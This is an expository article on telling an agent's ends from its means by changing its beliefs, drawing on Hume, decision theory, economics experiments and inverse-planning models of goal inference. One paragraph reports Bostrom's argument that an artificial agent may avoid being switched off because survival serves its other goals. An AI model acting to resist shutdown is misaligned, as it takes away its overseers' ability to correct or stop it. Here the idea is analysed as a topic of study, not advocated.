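# Inferring an agent's terminal goals by changing its beliefs

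## Ends, means and the problem of telling them apart

An agent can pursue an outcome for its own sake or because it expects the outcome to lead to something else it wants. Philosophers call the first kind of outcome an end and the second a means, while writers on artificial intelligence call them terminal and instrumental goals. Both can produce exactly the same behaviour, so watching an agent may not be enough to tell which kind it is pursuing. One way to find out is to change what the agent believes about the consequences of its actions, without changing the actual consequences, and see whether its behaviour changes.

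*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example in which an AI assistant infers Alice's likes and dislikes from her choices. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may not care for sweet food and enjoy vegetables more. Or she may choose vegetables because she wants to be healthy and believes they are better for her, even though she might dislike eating them.

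The assistant needs to know whether Alice eats vegetables because she enjoys them or for her health. If she enjoys them, it should cook them more often. If she would love ice cream but gives it up for her health, Marklund and colleagues argue, it should look for a healthier ice cream. An assistant that guesses wrong may keep serving her vegetables she only tolerates, or offer her a low-sugar dessert she doesn't want. The mistake can stay hidden until circumstances change. Suppose a new pill gives Alice all the health benefits of vegetables. If she ate them only for her health, she would gladly stop, but an assistant that had concluded that she enjoys them would keep cooking them. According to Marklund and colleagues, the methods now commonly used to infer a person's goals from their choices tend to mistake means for ends in this way.

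### Goals, beliefs and expected utility

A terminal goal is an outcome the agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is an outcome the agent pursues only because it believes the outcome leads to something else it values. For the health-minded Alice, eating vegetables is an instrumental goal. Health may be her terminal goal, or it may be a means to something else, such as a long life.

The word "only" matters in the second definition because people often want a thing both for itself and for its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child did badly. The child's welfare is a terminal goal of his that is also useful to him. Similarly, Alice might quite like vegetables but eat more of them because she thinks they are good for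 her. Some desires fit neither definition neatly. A person who wants to be tolerant may want to hold back from yelling at a drunken reveler outside the window. Holding back is an instance of tolerance, not a way to bring it about later, and philosophers call the desire to hold back a realizer desire. Likewise, if Alice eats vegetables because she wants to live as a vegetarian, eating them is part of what she wants rather than a step towards it.

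Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the idea that every action aims at some good, and gives health as the end of medicine and a ship as the end of shipbuilding. In the second chapter he adds that people cannot choose everything for the sake of something else, since the series would then go on without limit and leave desire "empty and futile". In 1751 the Scottish philosopher David Hume presented the same argument as a conversation in *An enquiry concerning the principles of morals*. A man asked why he exercises will answer that he wants to keep his health. If asked why he wants health, he will reply that sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason, because he has reached what Hume calls an "ultimate End". Hume noted that the man might also answer the question about health by saying that he needs it for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure,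 so a single goal can serve several ends at once.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the terminal goals of artificial agents "final goals". His discussion of self-preservation includes a case much like Alice's. Humans seem to place some final value on their own survival. A designer could build an artificial agent that places none on its survival, but under a fairly wide range of conditions it would still have a reason to stay running, because it could then do more for its future goals. Someone who saw a machine avoid being switched off could not tell from this alone whether it valued survival itself or something that survival made possible.

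A belief is something the agent takes to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are right when they match the world, and desires to imperatives, which are satisfied when the world comes to match them. Philosophers still dispute what this comparison amounts to, and some have asked whether a state of mind could be both a belief and a desire, called a "besire". On Bostrom's account, Hume held that belief and motive are separate and that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A method that works by changing beliefs needs beliefs and goals to be separate enough that someone can change a belief without changing the goal, but it does not need all of Hume's theory.

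Decision theory combines the two in one formula. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each outcome counts in proportion to how likely the agent thinks it is, given the action:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is an action, the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a, and U(o) is the utility of o. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the theory's basic rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". P represents the agent's beliefs, and U represents its terminal goals.

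The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of someone deciding whether to give penicillin to a sister who has pneumonia. The sister's survival has utility 1 and her death has utility 0. The person believes she has a 0.9 chance of living with the drug and a 0.3 chance without it. Giving the drug therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so the person gives it. Penicillin does not appear in the utility function, although the person would naturally say "I want to give my sister penicillin".

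Alice could choose vegetables over ice cream because she loves eating vegetables or because she wants to be healthy. In an example with invented numbers, an Alice who loves vegetables gives utility 1 to eating them, 0 to eating ice cream, and no weight to health, so she chooses vegetables. A health-minded Alice gives utility 10 to good health, 2 to the pleasure of ice cream, and 0 to the taste of vegetables. She believes that her chance of good health is 80 percent if she eats vegetables and 50 percent if she eats ice cream. Vegetables then have an expected utility of 8 and ice cream has 7 (5 for health plus 2 for pleasure), so she also chooses vegetables.

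The assistant sees part of Alice's policy. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may observe. Marklund and colleagues define it formally as a function that gives the probability of each action in every state. The Alice who loves vegetables and the Alice who wants to be healthy follow the same policy at an ordinary dinner, but their policies may differ in situations the assistant has never seen, such as when Alice has just read that vegetables are no better for her than ice cream.

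### Changing a belief and changing a payoff

The assistant could wait for Alice to change her mind, or compare her with people who already think differently. But whatever gave people their beliefs may also have influenced what they eat. Someone whose parents grew vegetables may have learned at home both to like them and to believe they are healthy. Across a population, the belief would then be correlated with eating vegetables, even if nobody had ever eaten them because of it.

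To get around this, a researcher has to set the belief from outside instead of watching it vary. In the study of causation, this is called an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines it as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes without interfering with the processes that govern the other variables. It gives the example of a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter normally determine the flame, and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. Someone who pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match sets the flame regardless of the gas. This changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the gas knob, because an intervention on a variable affects what it causes, not what normally causes it. Randomized drug trials aim to do the same by using a coin flip to decide who takes the drug, so that education and health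 insurance no longer influence who takes it.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x, to distinguish it from observing that X has that value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why the difference matters. If Z causes both X and Y, and X has no effect on Y, then the observed value of X is evidence about Y, so P(Y | X = x) differs from P(Y). But P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), because setting X doesn't change Y or reveal anything about Z. In the case of the vegetable growers' children, Z is the upbringing, X the belief about health, and Y the eating.

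The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists the conditions that the philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock place on an intervention, which can be applied to Alice. Suppose somebody tries to change her belief by giving her an article about nutrition. The article alone must determine what she believes, so that her upbringing no longer affects the belief. It must not affect her eating except through the belief, as it might if it included photographs of sundaes. Whoever gives her the article must not have picked her because she was already growing tired of vegetables, since her boredom could then explain a switch to ice cream. Other influences on her dinner, such as what is in the fridge, must stay the same.

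If the article meets these conditions and convinces Alice that vegetables do nothing for her health, it is a belief intervention, an outside change to an agent's beliefs that leaves the real consequences of its actions the same. Vegetables are still as good for her as they were before she read it. The new belief can also be true, as it would be if Alice had been overrating vegetables and an accurate article corrected her.

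An incentive intervention is an outside change to the real payoffs of the agent's actions, such as a payment, a tax or a penalty. Suppose Alice's employer pays her five dollars each time she chooses ice cream. She has to hear about the money for it to influence her, so incentives also work through beliefs, but here the actual payoff has changed along with her belief. If she switches, the employer learns that she prefers ice cream with five dollars to vegetables without. This puts a rough price on her preference for vegetables but doesn't show whether the preference came from taste or from concern for her health. The article, by contrast, removes one particular reason for eating vegetables.

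### The everyday test

People already use an informal version of the belief intervention when they ask each other, "Would you still want it if you thought it led to nothing else?" The answer shows whether the person is treating the thing as an end or as a means. The reasoning comes from Hume, who argued that if we were completely indifferent to an end, we would be just as indifferent to the means.

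G. E. Moore proposed a similar test in moral philosophy. To find out what is good in itself, he suggested asking which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002). This differs from the everyday question of what somebody wants. A person can want something for its own sake even if it is not good in itself, so answering one question does not settle the other.

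In the everyday test, the agent must imagine only that the expected benefits are gone, not that some new harm has arrived, because a large enough harm can outweigh an end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the extreme case of a person who wants to save a sister's life but would refuse to if saving her caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. The refusal would show that the person cares about other things too, not that the sister's life was only a means to something else. Similarly, an Alice who loves vegetables for their taste would stop eating them if she thought they contained poison.

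Alice may not know why she eats vegetables, or she may prefer to give a more flattering account. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* recommends questions of the form "Would you do X if Y" for tracing where our values come from, but warns that the project is full of pitfalls, since we cannot print out the whole network of values derived from other values and probably do not even store its history. Imagining that vegetables are useless is also different from believing it when ordering a meal, and a rat cannot answer such questions at all. A belief intervention avoids the need to ask, because the agent really does hold the new belief and we can observe what it does next. The following sections examine when such a test is possible and when its result can be trusted.

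## Why a change of belief can separate ends from means

In the invented numbers above, the Alice who loves vegetables and the Alice who wants to be healthy both prefer vegetables to ice cream by a margin of 1. A payment worth more than 1 would persuade either of them to take the ice cream, and a payment worth less would persuade neither. But if both came to believe that vegetables do nothing for health, only the health-minded Alice would switch to ice cream.

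### What an outcome is worth to an agent

Suppose an agent can bring about an outcome M, which it believes makes another outcome E more likely. Let w_M be the utility of M in itself and w_E the utility of E in itself. These are the agent's terminal weights. The agent thinks E has probability p if it leaves M alone and p + d if it brings M about, so d is the difference it believes M makes. The expected utility formula then gives:

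With M: w_M + (p + d) × w_E

Without M: p × w_E

Subtracting the second line from the first gives what M is worth to the agent:

w_M + d × w_E

The term w_M is the terminal part of M's worth, and d × w_E is the instrumental part. Marklund and colleagues make the same distinction with the terms reward, which is what a state is worth in itself, and value, which adds the reward expected to follow from it. Here w_M is M's reward, and the sum corresponds to its value. People choose by value, so their choices depend on the sum and not on w_M alone. For example, a buyer comparing two cars considers how well each will age.

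For example, suppose an observer watches three hotel guests, Ann, Ben and Cara, decide each evening whether to pay for a swim. The swim is M and a good night's sleep is E. All three believe that swimming raises their chance of sleeping well by 50 percentage points, so d = 0.5. If we measure utility in dollars, the swim's worth to a guest is the most they would pay for it.

| Guest | Swim itself (w_M) | Good sleep (w_E) | Will pay if d = 0.5 | Same, with a $3 bonus | Will pay if d = 0.25 | Will pay if d = 0 |
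|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $0 | $14 | $7 | $10 | $3.50 | $0 |
| Ben | $2 | $10 | $7 | $10 | $4.50 | $2 |
| Cara | $7 | $0 | $7 | $10 | $7 | $7 |

Ann swims only to sleep better, Cara swims only because she loves it, and Ben swims partly for each reason. Each will pay up to $7 to swim. If the hotel charges $6, they all swim, and if it charges $8, none of them do.

Suppose the hotel pays a bonus b to everyone who swims. The swim is then worth w_M + d × w_E + b, which is 7 + b for all three. Trying more bonuses and fees would only let the hotel measure the $7 more precisely, because money changes the total without changing how much of the $7 comes from w_M and how much from d × w_E.

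A change in d does affect the two parts differently. If the guests come to believe that swimming has no effect on sleep, d falls to 0 and the swim is worth only w_M, which is $0 to Ann, $2 to Ben and $7 to Cara. Because p cancelled out of the formula, it doesn't matter whether the guests now expect to sleep well or badly in any case. A guest might pay different amounts in those two situations, perhaps because a swim is more fun for someone who isn't dreading the night, and the simple formula does not describe such a guest.

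The researcher can find w_M without reducing d to 0. The worth of the swim is a linear function of d, with slope w_E and intercept w_M, so measuring it at two values of d is enough to find both. Ben will pay $7 when d is 0.5 and $4.50 when d is 0.25. The price drops by $2.50 when d drops by 0.25, so w_E is $10, and extending the line to d = 0 gives a w_M of $2. This is useful when the researcher can't change a belief completely. Ben might accept that swimming helps half as much as he thought but never accept that it doesn't help at all. A third measurement would test whether the relationship is linear.

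The calculation requires knowing the agent's own estimate of d. Suppose a researcher tells Ann that swimming does nothing for sleep, and she mostly believes it but still suspects a 10-point benefit. She will pay $1.40, and a researcher who takes d to be 0 will conclude that she slightly enjoys swimming. The weights must also stay the same while the belief changes. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* includes this condition in its claim that instrumental value depends strictly on beliefs of fact "given a fixed utility function". If the news about sleep also made Ben like swimming less, his new price would reflect a changed w_M as well as a changed d. If swimming serves other ends, such as fitness, each adds its own term to the sum, and the researcher will mistake any omitted term for part of w_M.

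### Earnings and the choice of a college major

*Determinants of College Major Choice* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2011) estimates how much students choose a subject for the money and how much because they like it. The researchers asked undergraduates at New York University what they expected to earn with a degree in each of several fields, and how likely they were to graduate in each. Then they showed the students accurate figures for what graduates in those fields earn. Some students had guessed too high and others too low. The students revised their expectations about their own earnings, and the researchers asked again how likely they were to choose each field.

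The information changed what the students believed about earnings without changing what any job paid. Wiswall and Zafar compared each student's answers before and after receiving it, so they could hold the student's taste for a subject constant and measure how much plans changed with expected earnings. Estimates from the initial answers alone considerably overstated the importance of earnings, because students who liked a subject also tended to expect it to pay more. The estimates that used the change in beliefs showed that tastes were the dominant factor, and that a 1 percent rise in the earnings a student expected from a major raised the probability of choosing it by only about 0.03 to 0.07 percent.

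But "tastes" here includes enjoyment of the coursework, the non-financial attractions of the jobs a major leads to, and the difficulty of switching subjects partway through a degree. A student who picks biology because it might lead to a job outdoors would count as having a taste for biology, even if biology is purely a means to that job. The experiment therefore separates the pursuit of earnings from all other motives, but it doesn't fully separate means from ends. It also measured what students said they would probably do rather than what they later did.

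### Incentives also work through beliefs

A $3 bonus for swimming, like the five dollars from Alice's employer, has no effect on a guest who never hears of it or doubts that the hotel will pay. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives an everyday example of the same dependence on belief. Someone puts the car keys in a pocket to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there, and takes the keys back out. The earthquake removed the reason for the trip, but without the radio report the person would still have driven to the supermarket.

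Even a change in attention can affect what people do. In an experiment reported in *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) posted tax-inclusive prices for 750 products at a grocery store for three weeks. Shoppers owed the same amount as before, but demand for those products fell by 8 percent. Chetty and colleagues conclude that people underreact to a tax that isn't displayed because they don't pay attention to it, rather than because they are mistaken about it.

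Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) ran an experiment on charitable giving that held the payoffs constant and varied only what participants knew about them. Participants started with $18 for themselves and $2 for a charity, or with $15 and $5, and could then give the charity more. Some learned only these starting amounts. Others learned that they had begun with $20 and that the charity's share was a tax on it. Participants who knew about the tax gave $3 less when the charity started with $5 instead of $2, but those who didn't know gave no less. A person who cared only about how much the charity received should have given the same amount whether or not they knew about the tax.

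So a researcher can sometimes set d to 0 by changing the world, as long as the agent finds out. Suppose the hotel soundproofs its bedrooms so well that every guest is certain to sleep soundly. Swimming then makes no difference to the chance of good sleep, which is 1 either way. But if the hotel does the work in secret, Ann will still pay $7 that evening, because she believes she needs the swim. Someone who knew about the soundproofing but not about her ignorance might conclude that she loved swimming. The change can't serve as a test until she learns of it, either from the hotel or by sleeping well on nights when she skips the pool. A later section gives a formal version of this test, which cuts the link between an outcome and its effects.

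In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman had each participant choose a charity and gave them $10 (in one session $15) to keep or share with it. The researchers topped up each gift so that the charity always received that same amount in total, and they told participants in the instructions that giving would not change what the charity received. Of the 102 people who later answered a question showing they understood this, 57 percent gave something. The average gift was about a fifth of the money. Economists call the satisfaction of giving, apart from any good the gift does, a "warm glow". If we treat giving as M and the charity's income as E, the warm glow is w_M.

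Crumpler and Grossman consider other explanations. Each dollar given saved the researchers a dollar, so some participants may have given to help them. Others may have given because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Some may still have been confused about the rules, and a confused participant could err only by giving. In the later sessions, the researchers added a short quiz just before the decision to stress that the charity's total was fixed. Among participants who understood the rules, 77 percent gave in the earlier sessions and 51 percent in the later ones. We would expect this drop if some of the earlier givers still half-believed that their money would help, as Ann still half-believed in the swim. But the sessions also differed in that only participants in the earlier ones could have their names listed as donors.

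### Taxation queries in Boolean games

In one setting, a questioner can recover an agent's goal through payoffs alone. Each agent in a Boolean game controls some variables, which we can picture as on/off switches. Its goal is a logical formula, such as "x is on or y is on", which may include other agents' switches. *Designing Incentives for Boolean Games* (Endriss, Kraus and colleagues, 2011) adds an outsider, the principal, who can tax any setting of any switch. An agent in this model always prefers reaching its goal to missing it, whatever the tax, and considers cost only after that. The paper compares this to a person's goal of staying alive, which no tax would persuade them to give up. The principal already knows the agents' goals and uses taxes to steer the agents towards a result it wants.

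*Boolean Games* (Adiga, Kraus and colleagues, 2020) used the taxes to find out goals that the principal doesn't know. In a taxation query, the principal picks one combination of switch settings and puts a tax of 1 on the opposite setting of each switch, so only the chosen combination is free. If that combination satisfies the agent's goal, the agent takes it. If it doesn't, the agent pays to move to a combination that does. If the agent can't reach its goal at all, it takes the free combination and fails. The principal sees the final settings and whether the agent succeeded, so it can tell whether the combination it picked satisfies the goal.

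An agent with two switches might want either at least one on or exactly one on. To find out which, the principal sets the penalty for having both on to zero. An agent that wants at least one on will leave both on, while an agent that wants exactly one on will accept a penalty of 1 to turn one off. Four such queries cover every combination of the two switches and so determine the whole goal. Twenty switches have more than a million combinations, but the principal can use far fewer queries if it knows that the goal has a simple form. If the goal is to have at least k switches on, for some unknown k, Adiga and colleagues find k by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities, which takes about seven queries for 100 switches.

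With several agents, the principal needs them to settle into a Nash equilibrium, where no agent would gain by changing only its own switches. Some games have no such equilibrium. For example, if one agent wants two switches to match, another wants them to differ, and each controls one of the switches, then one of them always has a reason to change, whatever the taxes. Adiga and colleagues therefore let the principal inhibit agents, that is, prevent them from achieving their goals, so that they choose the cheapest settings. The principal inhibits everyone except a group whose goals have no switches in common, then questions the whole group at once. In simulations, the number of queries needed depended on how much the agents' goals overlapped rather than on the number of agents.

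The method requires the principal to know who controls each switch and which switches appear in each agent's goal, though not how the formula combines them. The agents must know the taxes and respond correctly to them and to each other. Adiga and colleagues concede that the principal seems to have "an unrealistic amount of control", but they show that in some games the inference can fail without it. If the principal sees only the switches and not whether the agents succeeded, it can't distinguish an agent whose goal is satisfied whatever happens from one whose goal is impossible, since both pay as little as they can.

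A tax succeeds here where the hotel's bonus failed because the principal can price the means and the end separately. If a guest could choose swimming and sleeping well independently, the principal could make "sleep well without swimming" free. Ann would accept it, and Cara would pay to swim. A real hotel would need soundproofing to offer good sleep without the swim. Ben is harder to represent because he values swimming at $2 and sleep at $10, while a goal in a Boolean game is either satisfied or not.

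The method can also find only goals that are switches in the game. If sleep were not a switch, Ann would keep swimming because she believed it helped her sleep, and every query would return "swim" as her goal. The principal would not learn that she was swimming in order to sleep.

In *Manipulating Boolean Games Through Communication*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues studied a version of these games in which the principal changes beliefs instead of taxes. Players may be wrong about facts that none of them controls, and the principal can announce the truth about those facts. In their example, Bob doesn't usually like the pub, and going costs him 10 while staying at home costs nothing. His goal is to be there with a woman who likes him, and he wrongly believes that she does. She wants to be in the pub only when he isn't, so one of them always wants to switch. When a friend tells Bob the truth, he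 realizes he can't achieve his goal and stays at home, although the cost of going to the pub hasn't changed.

Grant and colleagues knew Bob's goal from the start and used the announcement to bring the game to a stable state. An observer who didn't know his goal could use the same announcement to learn that he had not been going for the beer. Grant and colleagues also prove that announcing a fact that appears in nobody's goal leaves the game's stable outcomes unchanged, so if an announcement changes them, the fact must appear in at least one player's goal. But because the announcements are always truthful, this principal can correct Bob's false belief but could not have removed a true one.

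### Testing outcomes that nobody can produce

A researcher can separate a means from an end through payoffs only by controlling the end. A hotel can soundproof its rooms, and Crumpler and Grossman could guarantee a charity $10. Nobody can guarantee Alice good health for life or stop vegetables from affecting her body, but an article can change what she believes about vegetables. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a person who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would no longer see any use in giving it to a sick sister, even if the drug stayed the same.

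Cost and time can also rule out a real change. Wiswall and Zafar could not have raised the pay of every engineering graduate and waited the length of a career to see how students responded, but they could show students a table of earnings and ask about their plans again in the same study.

Some outcomes are too dangerous to bring about. Suppose a night watchman checks a gas valve every hour, and his employer wonders whether he does it to prevent an explosion or because he likes the routine. The employer can make him believe the checks matter more by telling him there is a leak, without creating one.

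Telling him the opposite, that the pipes are empty, would be a more direct test because it would remove the safety reason for checking. If he still made his rounds, safety could not be his only reason. But if the pipes were actually full, he might stop checking a live valve. An agent that acts on a false belief still faces the real consequences. The employer would do better to empty the pipes before telling him.

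## Inferring goals from observed behaviour

The night watchman's employer could also watch him without trying to change his beliefs. Psychologists and computer scientists have worked out in some detail how an observer can infer goals from actions. Their main method is inverse planning, in which the observer infers an agent's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

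### Inverse planning step by step

The observer starts with a model of planning. It takes a goal and a set of beliefs and gives the probability of each action. A perfect planner would always choose the best action, but people slip, so most models only make better actions more likely:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

Here Q(a) is the expected value of action a, given the agent's goal and beliefs, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always picks the best action when β is very high.

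The observer also needs a prior, which is the probability of each combination of goal and belief before the agent does anything. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination after the observer has seen the actions:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(goal, belief)

The planning model runs forwards, from goals and beliefs to actions, and Bayes' rule runs it backwards.

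Suppose Dan stands in the middle of a row of five squares with a closed cupboard at each end. One holds tea and the other coffee. Dan wants one of the drinks and has a belief about which cupboard it is in. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so a step in the wrong direction adds 2 to his total penalty, because he has to walk back. If β is about 1.1, he steps towards the cupboard he is aiming for with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1.

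The observer sees Dan take two steps left and reach the left cupboard. This path has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if he was aiming for that cupboard and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if he was aiming for the other. Suppose the observer's prior is 60 percent that Dan wants tea and, independently, 70 percent that he thinks the tea is on the left.

| Dan wants | Dan believes | Prior | Probability of the path | Probability after the path |
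|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea is on the left | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.770 |
| Coffee | Coffee is on the left | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.220 |
| Tea | Coffee is on the left | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Coffee | Tea is on the left | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

The path almost rules out the combinations in which Dan walks away from the drink he wants. But it fits a tea drinker who thinks the tea is on the left exactly as well as a coffee drinker who thinks the coffee is there. The tea explanation was 3.5 times as likely as the coffee one before Dan moved and still is afterwards, so the observer favours it only because of the prior. Seeing Dan make the same walk again with the same belief would not change the ratio.

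Changing Dan's beliefs would show whether he wants tea or coffee. If somebody convinced him that the tea was in the right cupboard and the coffee in the left, he would go right for tea or left for coffee. Dan might also have no interest in either drink and simply like standing at the left end of the room. The table doesn't include that explanation, so the observer can't infer it, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations the observer has listed. To test it, somebody would have to convince Dan that both cupboards were empty and see whether he still went left.

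### How people infer goals in simple mazes

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people's judgements about goals follow this kind of calculation. They showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, and told them that the dots were intelligent aliens. The grid contained three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall, which sometimes had a gap. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each goal.

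The researchers compared these ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal and treated every detour as noise. The second allowed the goal to change along the way. The third allowed the dot to visit one subgoal before its final goal. The fourth ignored planning and used a simple rule that the dot's goal was whatever it had just moved towards.

In a second experiment, 16 participants saw the whole path first and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 participants watched a dot make several trips to one visible goal and then predicted its route from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements.

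| Model | Goal during the path | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the simple rule did almost as well as the best planning model, because all four models made similar predictions for most of the animations. The evidence for inverse planning comes from a small group of trials in which the wall had a gap. When a dot walked around the wall instead of through the gap, participants thought it less likely to be heading for B, since the gap would have been the shorter way there. Even when the dot's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the simple rule predicted about equal ratings.

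The third experiment comes closest to addressing the difference between means and ends. On some trips the dot went out of its way to pass through a particular empty square. If it did this from several starting places, participants expected it to do so again, and they expected this more strongly when the detours were longer. Baker and colleagues compare the dot to a person who passes the same spot on the way home from both work and the doctor's office, which suggests that the person means to stop there.

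But the subgoal model represents only that the dot wants to reach the square first, not why. Someone who stops at the market every evening may need food for dinner or may enjoy the market, and would make the same detour either way.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

In the maze models, the dot knows the whole maze, so these models can't explain a trip based on a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. Or he might have been almost sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway. The same walk can result from a strong desire and little confidence that the library is open, or from a weaker desire and more confidence.

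Their model infers the agent's beliefs and goals together. It gives the agent a degree of belief in each possible state of the world and updates these beliefs as the agent sees more of its surroundings. In the experiment, a hungry student walks around a campus looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes visit, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck but walks past it to look behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The model infers that he likes Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck never appears.

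This works because the student's belief changes during the walk and the observer knows when. While he is still walking past the Korean truck, he could be hoping for either of the others. Once he has seen the Lebanese truck and turned away from it, only a preference for the Mexican truck explains the whole trip. His discovery has the same effect as a belief intervention, although nobody arranged it as one. It shows which truck he was hoping for, but not whether he wanted it for the food or to meet a friend in the queue.

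Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start about the hidden spot. The model's predictions correlated with their ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student always knows where every truck is, and 0.61 and 0.39 for a version in which he has beliefs but never updates them. These figures exclude trials that stopped midway, which many participants found confusing. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer than desires because people often move directly towards what they want, such as a glass, but no movement shows as directly what they think is in it.

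In *Using Inverse Planning and Theory of Mind for Social Goal Inference*, Tauber and Steyvers (2011) kept an agent's movements the same and varied what it could see. Their 28 participants watched a triangle move through a set of rooms and had to decide whether it was a cop trying to catch a robber or a robber trying to reach the loot without being caught. When the triangle had a clear view of the other figure and moved towards it, participants overwhelmingly answered "cop". When a closed door blocked the view, the same movement left them unsure, because a robber who didn't know the cop was there might also have gone that way. Models that tracked what the triangle could see matched the answers better than a model in which it knew everything.

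Tauber and Steyvers told participants in advance what cops and robbers want, because an agent may have several goals of differing importance, and an observer may be unable to find a unique set that explains its behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that people use beliefs to choose between known sets of goals, but not that they could have worked out the goals without being told them.

An observer can learn more about an agent's goal by choosing where to look. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer who may place one motion sensor in a grid to learn which of two goals an agent is heading for. A sensor on a square that lies on the best route to both goals will probably go off, but its signal is little evidence of which goal the agent has. A sensor just past the point where the routes divide is far more useful, even if it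 stays silent. The agent doesn't know about the sensor, so it behaves as it would have anyway. Better placement therefore can't help with someone like Dan, because both explanations of his behaviour predict the same steps all the way to the cupboard.

### Agents that plan badly

The models described so far treat mistakes as random slips in carrying out a good plan. People also make bad plans, often because they stop thinking too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models this with an agent that searches for a plan only until it has used up a limited, randomly drawn search budget. The agent then carries out the most promising partial plan and plans again when it reaches the end of that plan or something unexpected happens.

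The observer's program keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. As the agent moves, the program extends the plan in each guess by a few steps, gives more weight to the guesses that match the agent's moves, and replaces those that don't. Because it extends plans only as needed, it avoids working out a complete solution for every possible goal in advance.

In one puzzle used by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent has to collect keys and open doors to reach a gem. It sets off towards the blue gem, realizes that it needs another key, and goes back for it. In another puzzle, the agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but can then no longer reach the gem. Their program identifies the blue gem as the goal in both cases. Earlier methods that assume the agent can always reach its goal have trouble with the second case, because no plan can reach the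 blue gem after the mistake. They report that their method outperformed an approach that treats mistakes as noisy actions, often with orders of magnitude less computation.

The program can recognize that an agent picks up a key as a means of reaching a gem. It can do this because its list of possible goals includes gems. The list would need a separate entry for an agent that collected keys for their own sake. Allowing for bad planning also gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour. If Dan walks to the wrong cupboard, he may have a false belief about where the tea is, or he may know where it is and have failed to think.

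### Editing a belief in the observer's model

Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trained a neural network to infer beliefs and desires from simulated pedestrians. Each pedestrian has lasting preferences among 24 places for activities such as eating or attending class, and a list of the places it believes are open. Every place is in fact open, so any belief that one is closed is false. For each trip, the simulator picks a type of activity, then a place for it that the pedestrian believes is open, and then a nearly shortest route.

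The network receives some of a pedestrian's earlier trips and the start of the current one. It estimates the pedestrian's preferences and beliefs, and predicts the destination from these estimates and the current path. A researcher can therefore change one estimated belief and see how the prediction changes with everything else fixed. Doering and colleagues marked the pedestrian's actual destination as "believed closed" and the other places of the same type as "believed open". With half the path visible, the predicted probability of the actual destination fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones.

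This edit changes only the observer's picture of the pedestrian. The pedestrian's own belief and walk stay the same, so the edit is not a belief intervention. The drop shows how the network uses beliefs in its predictions. We could infer from it how a pedestrian reacts to a change of belief only if the network had learned that relationship correctly.

The researchers also made the corresponding change to the simulated pedestrian's mental state and ran the simulator to get a new destination. When they changed beliefs, the network's top prediction matched the new destination in only 6 to 9 percent of cases, and its top five predictions included that destination in 35 to 37 percent. The top-five results were better than chance but weak for a world with 24 places and rules the researchers wrote themselves.

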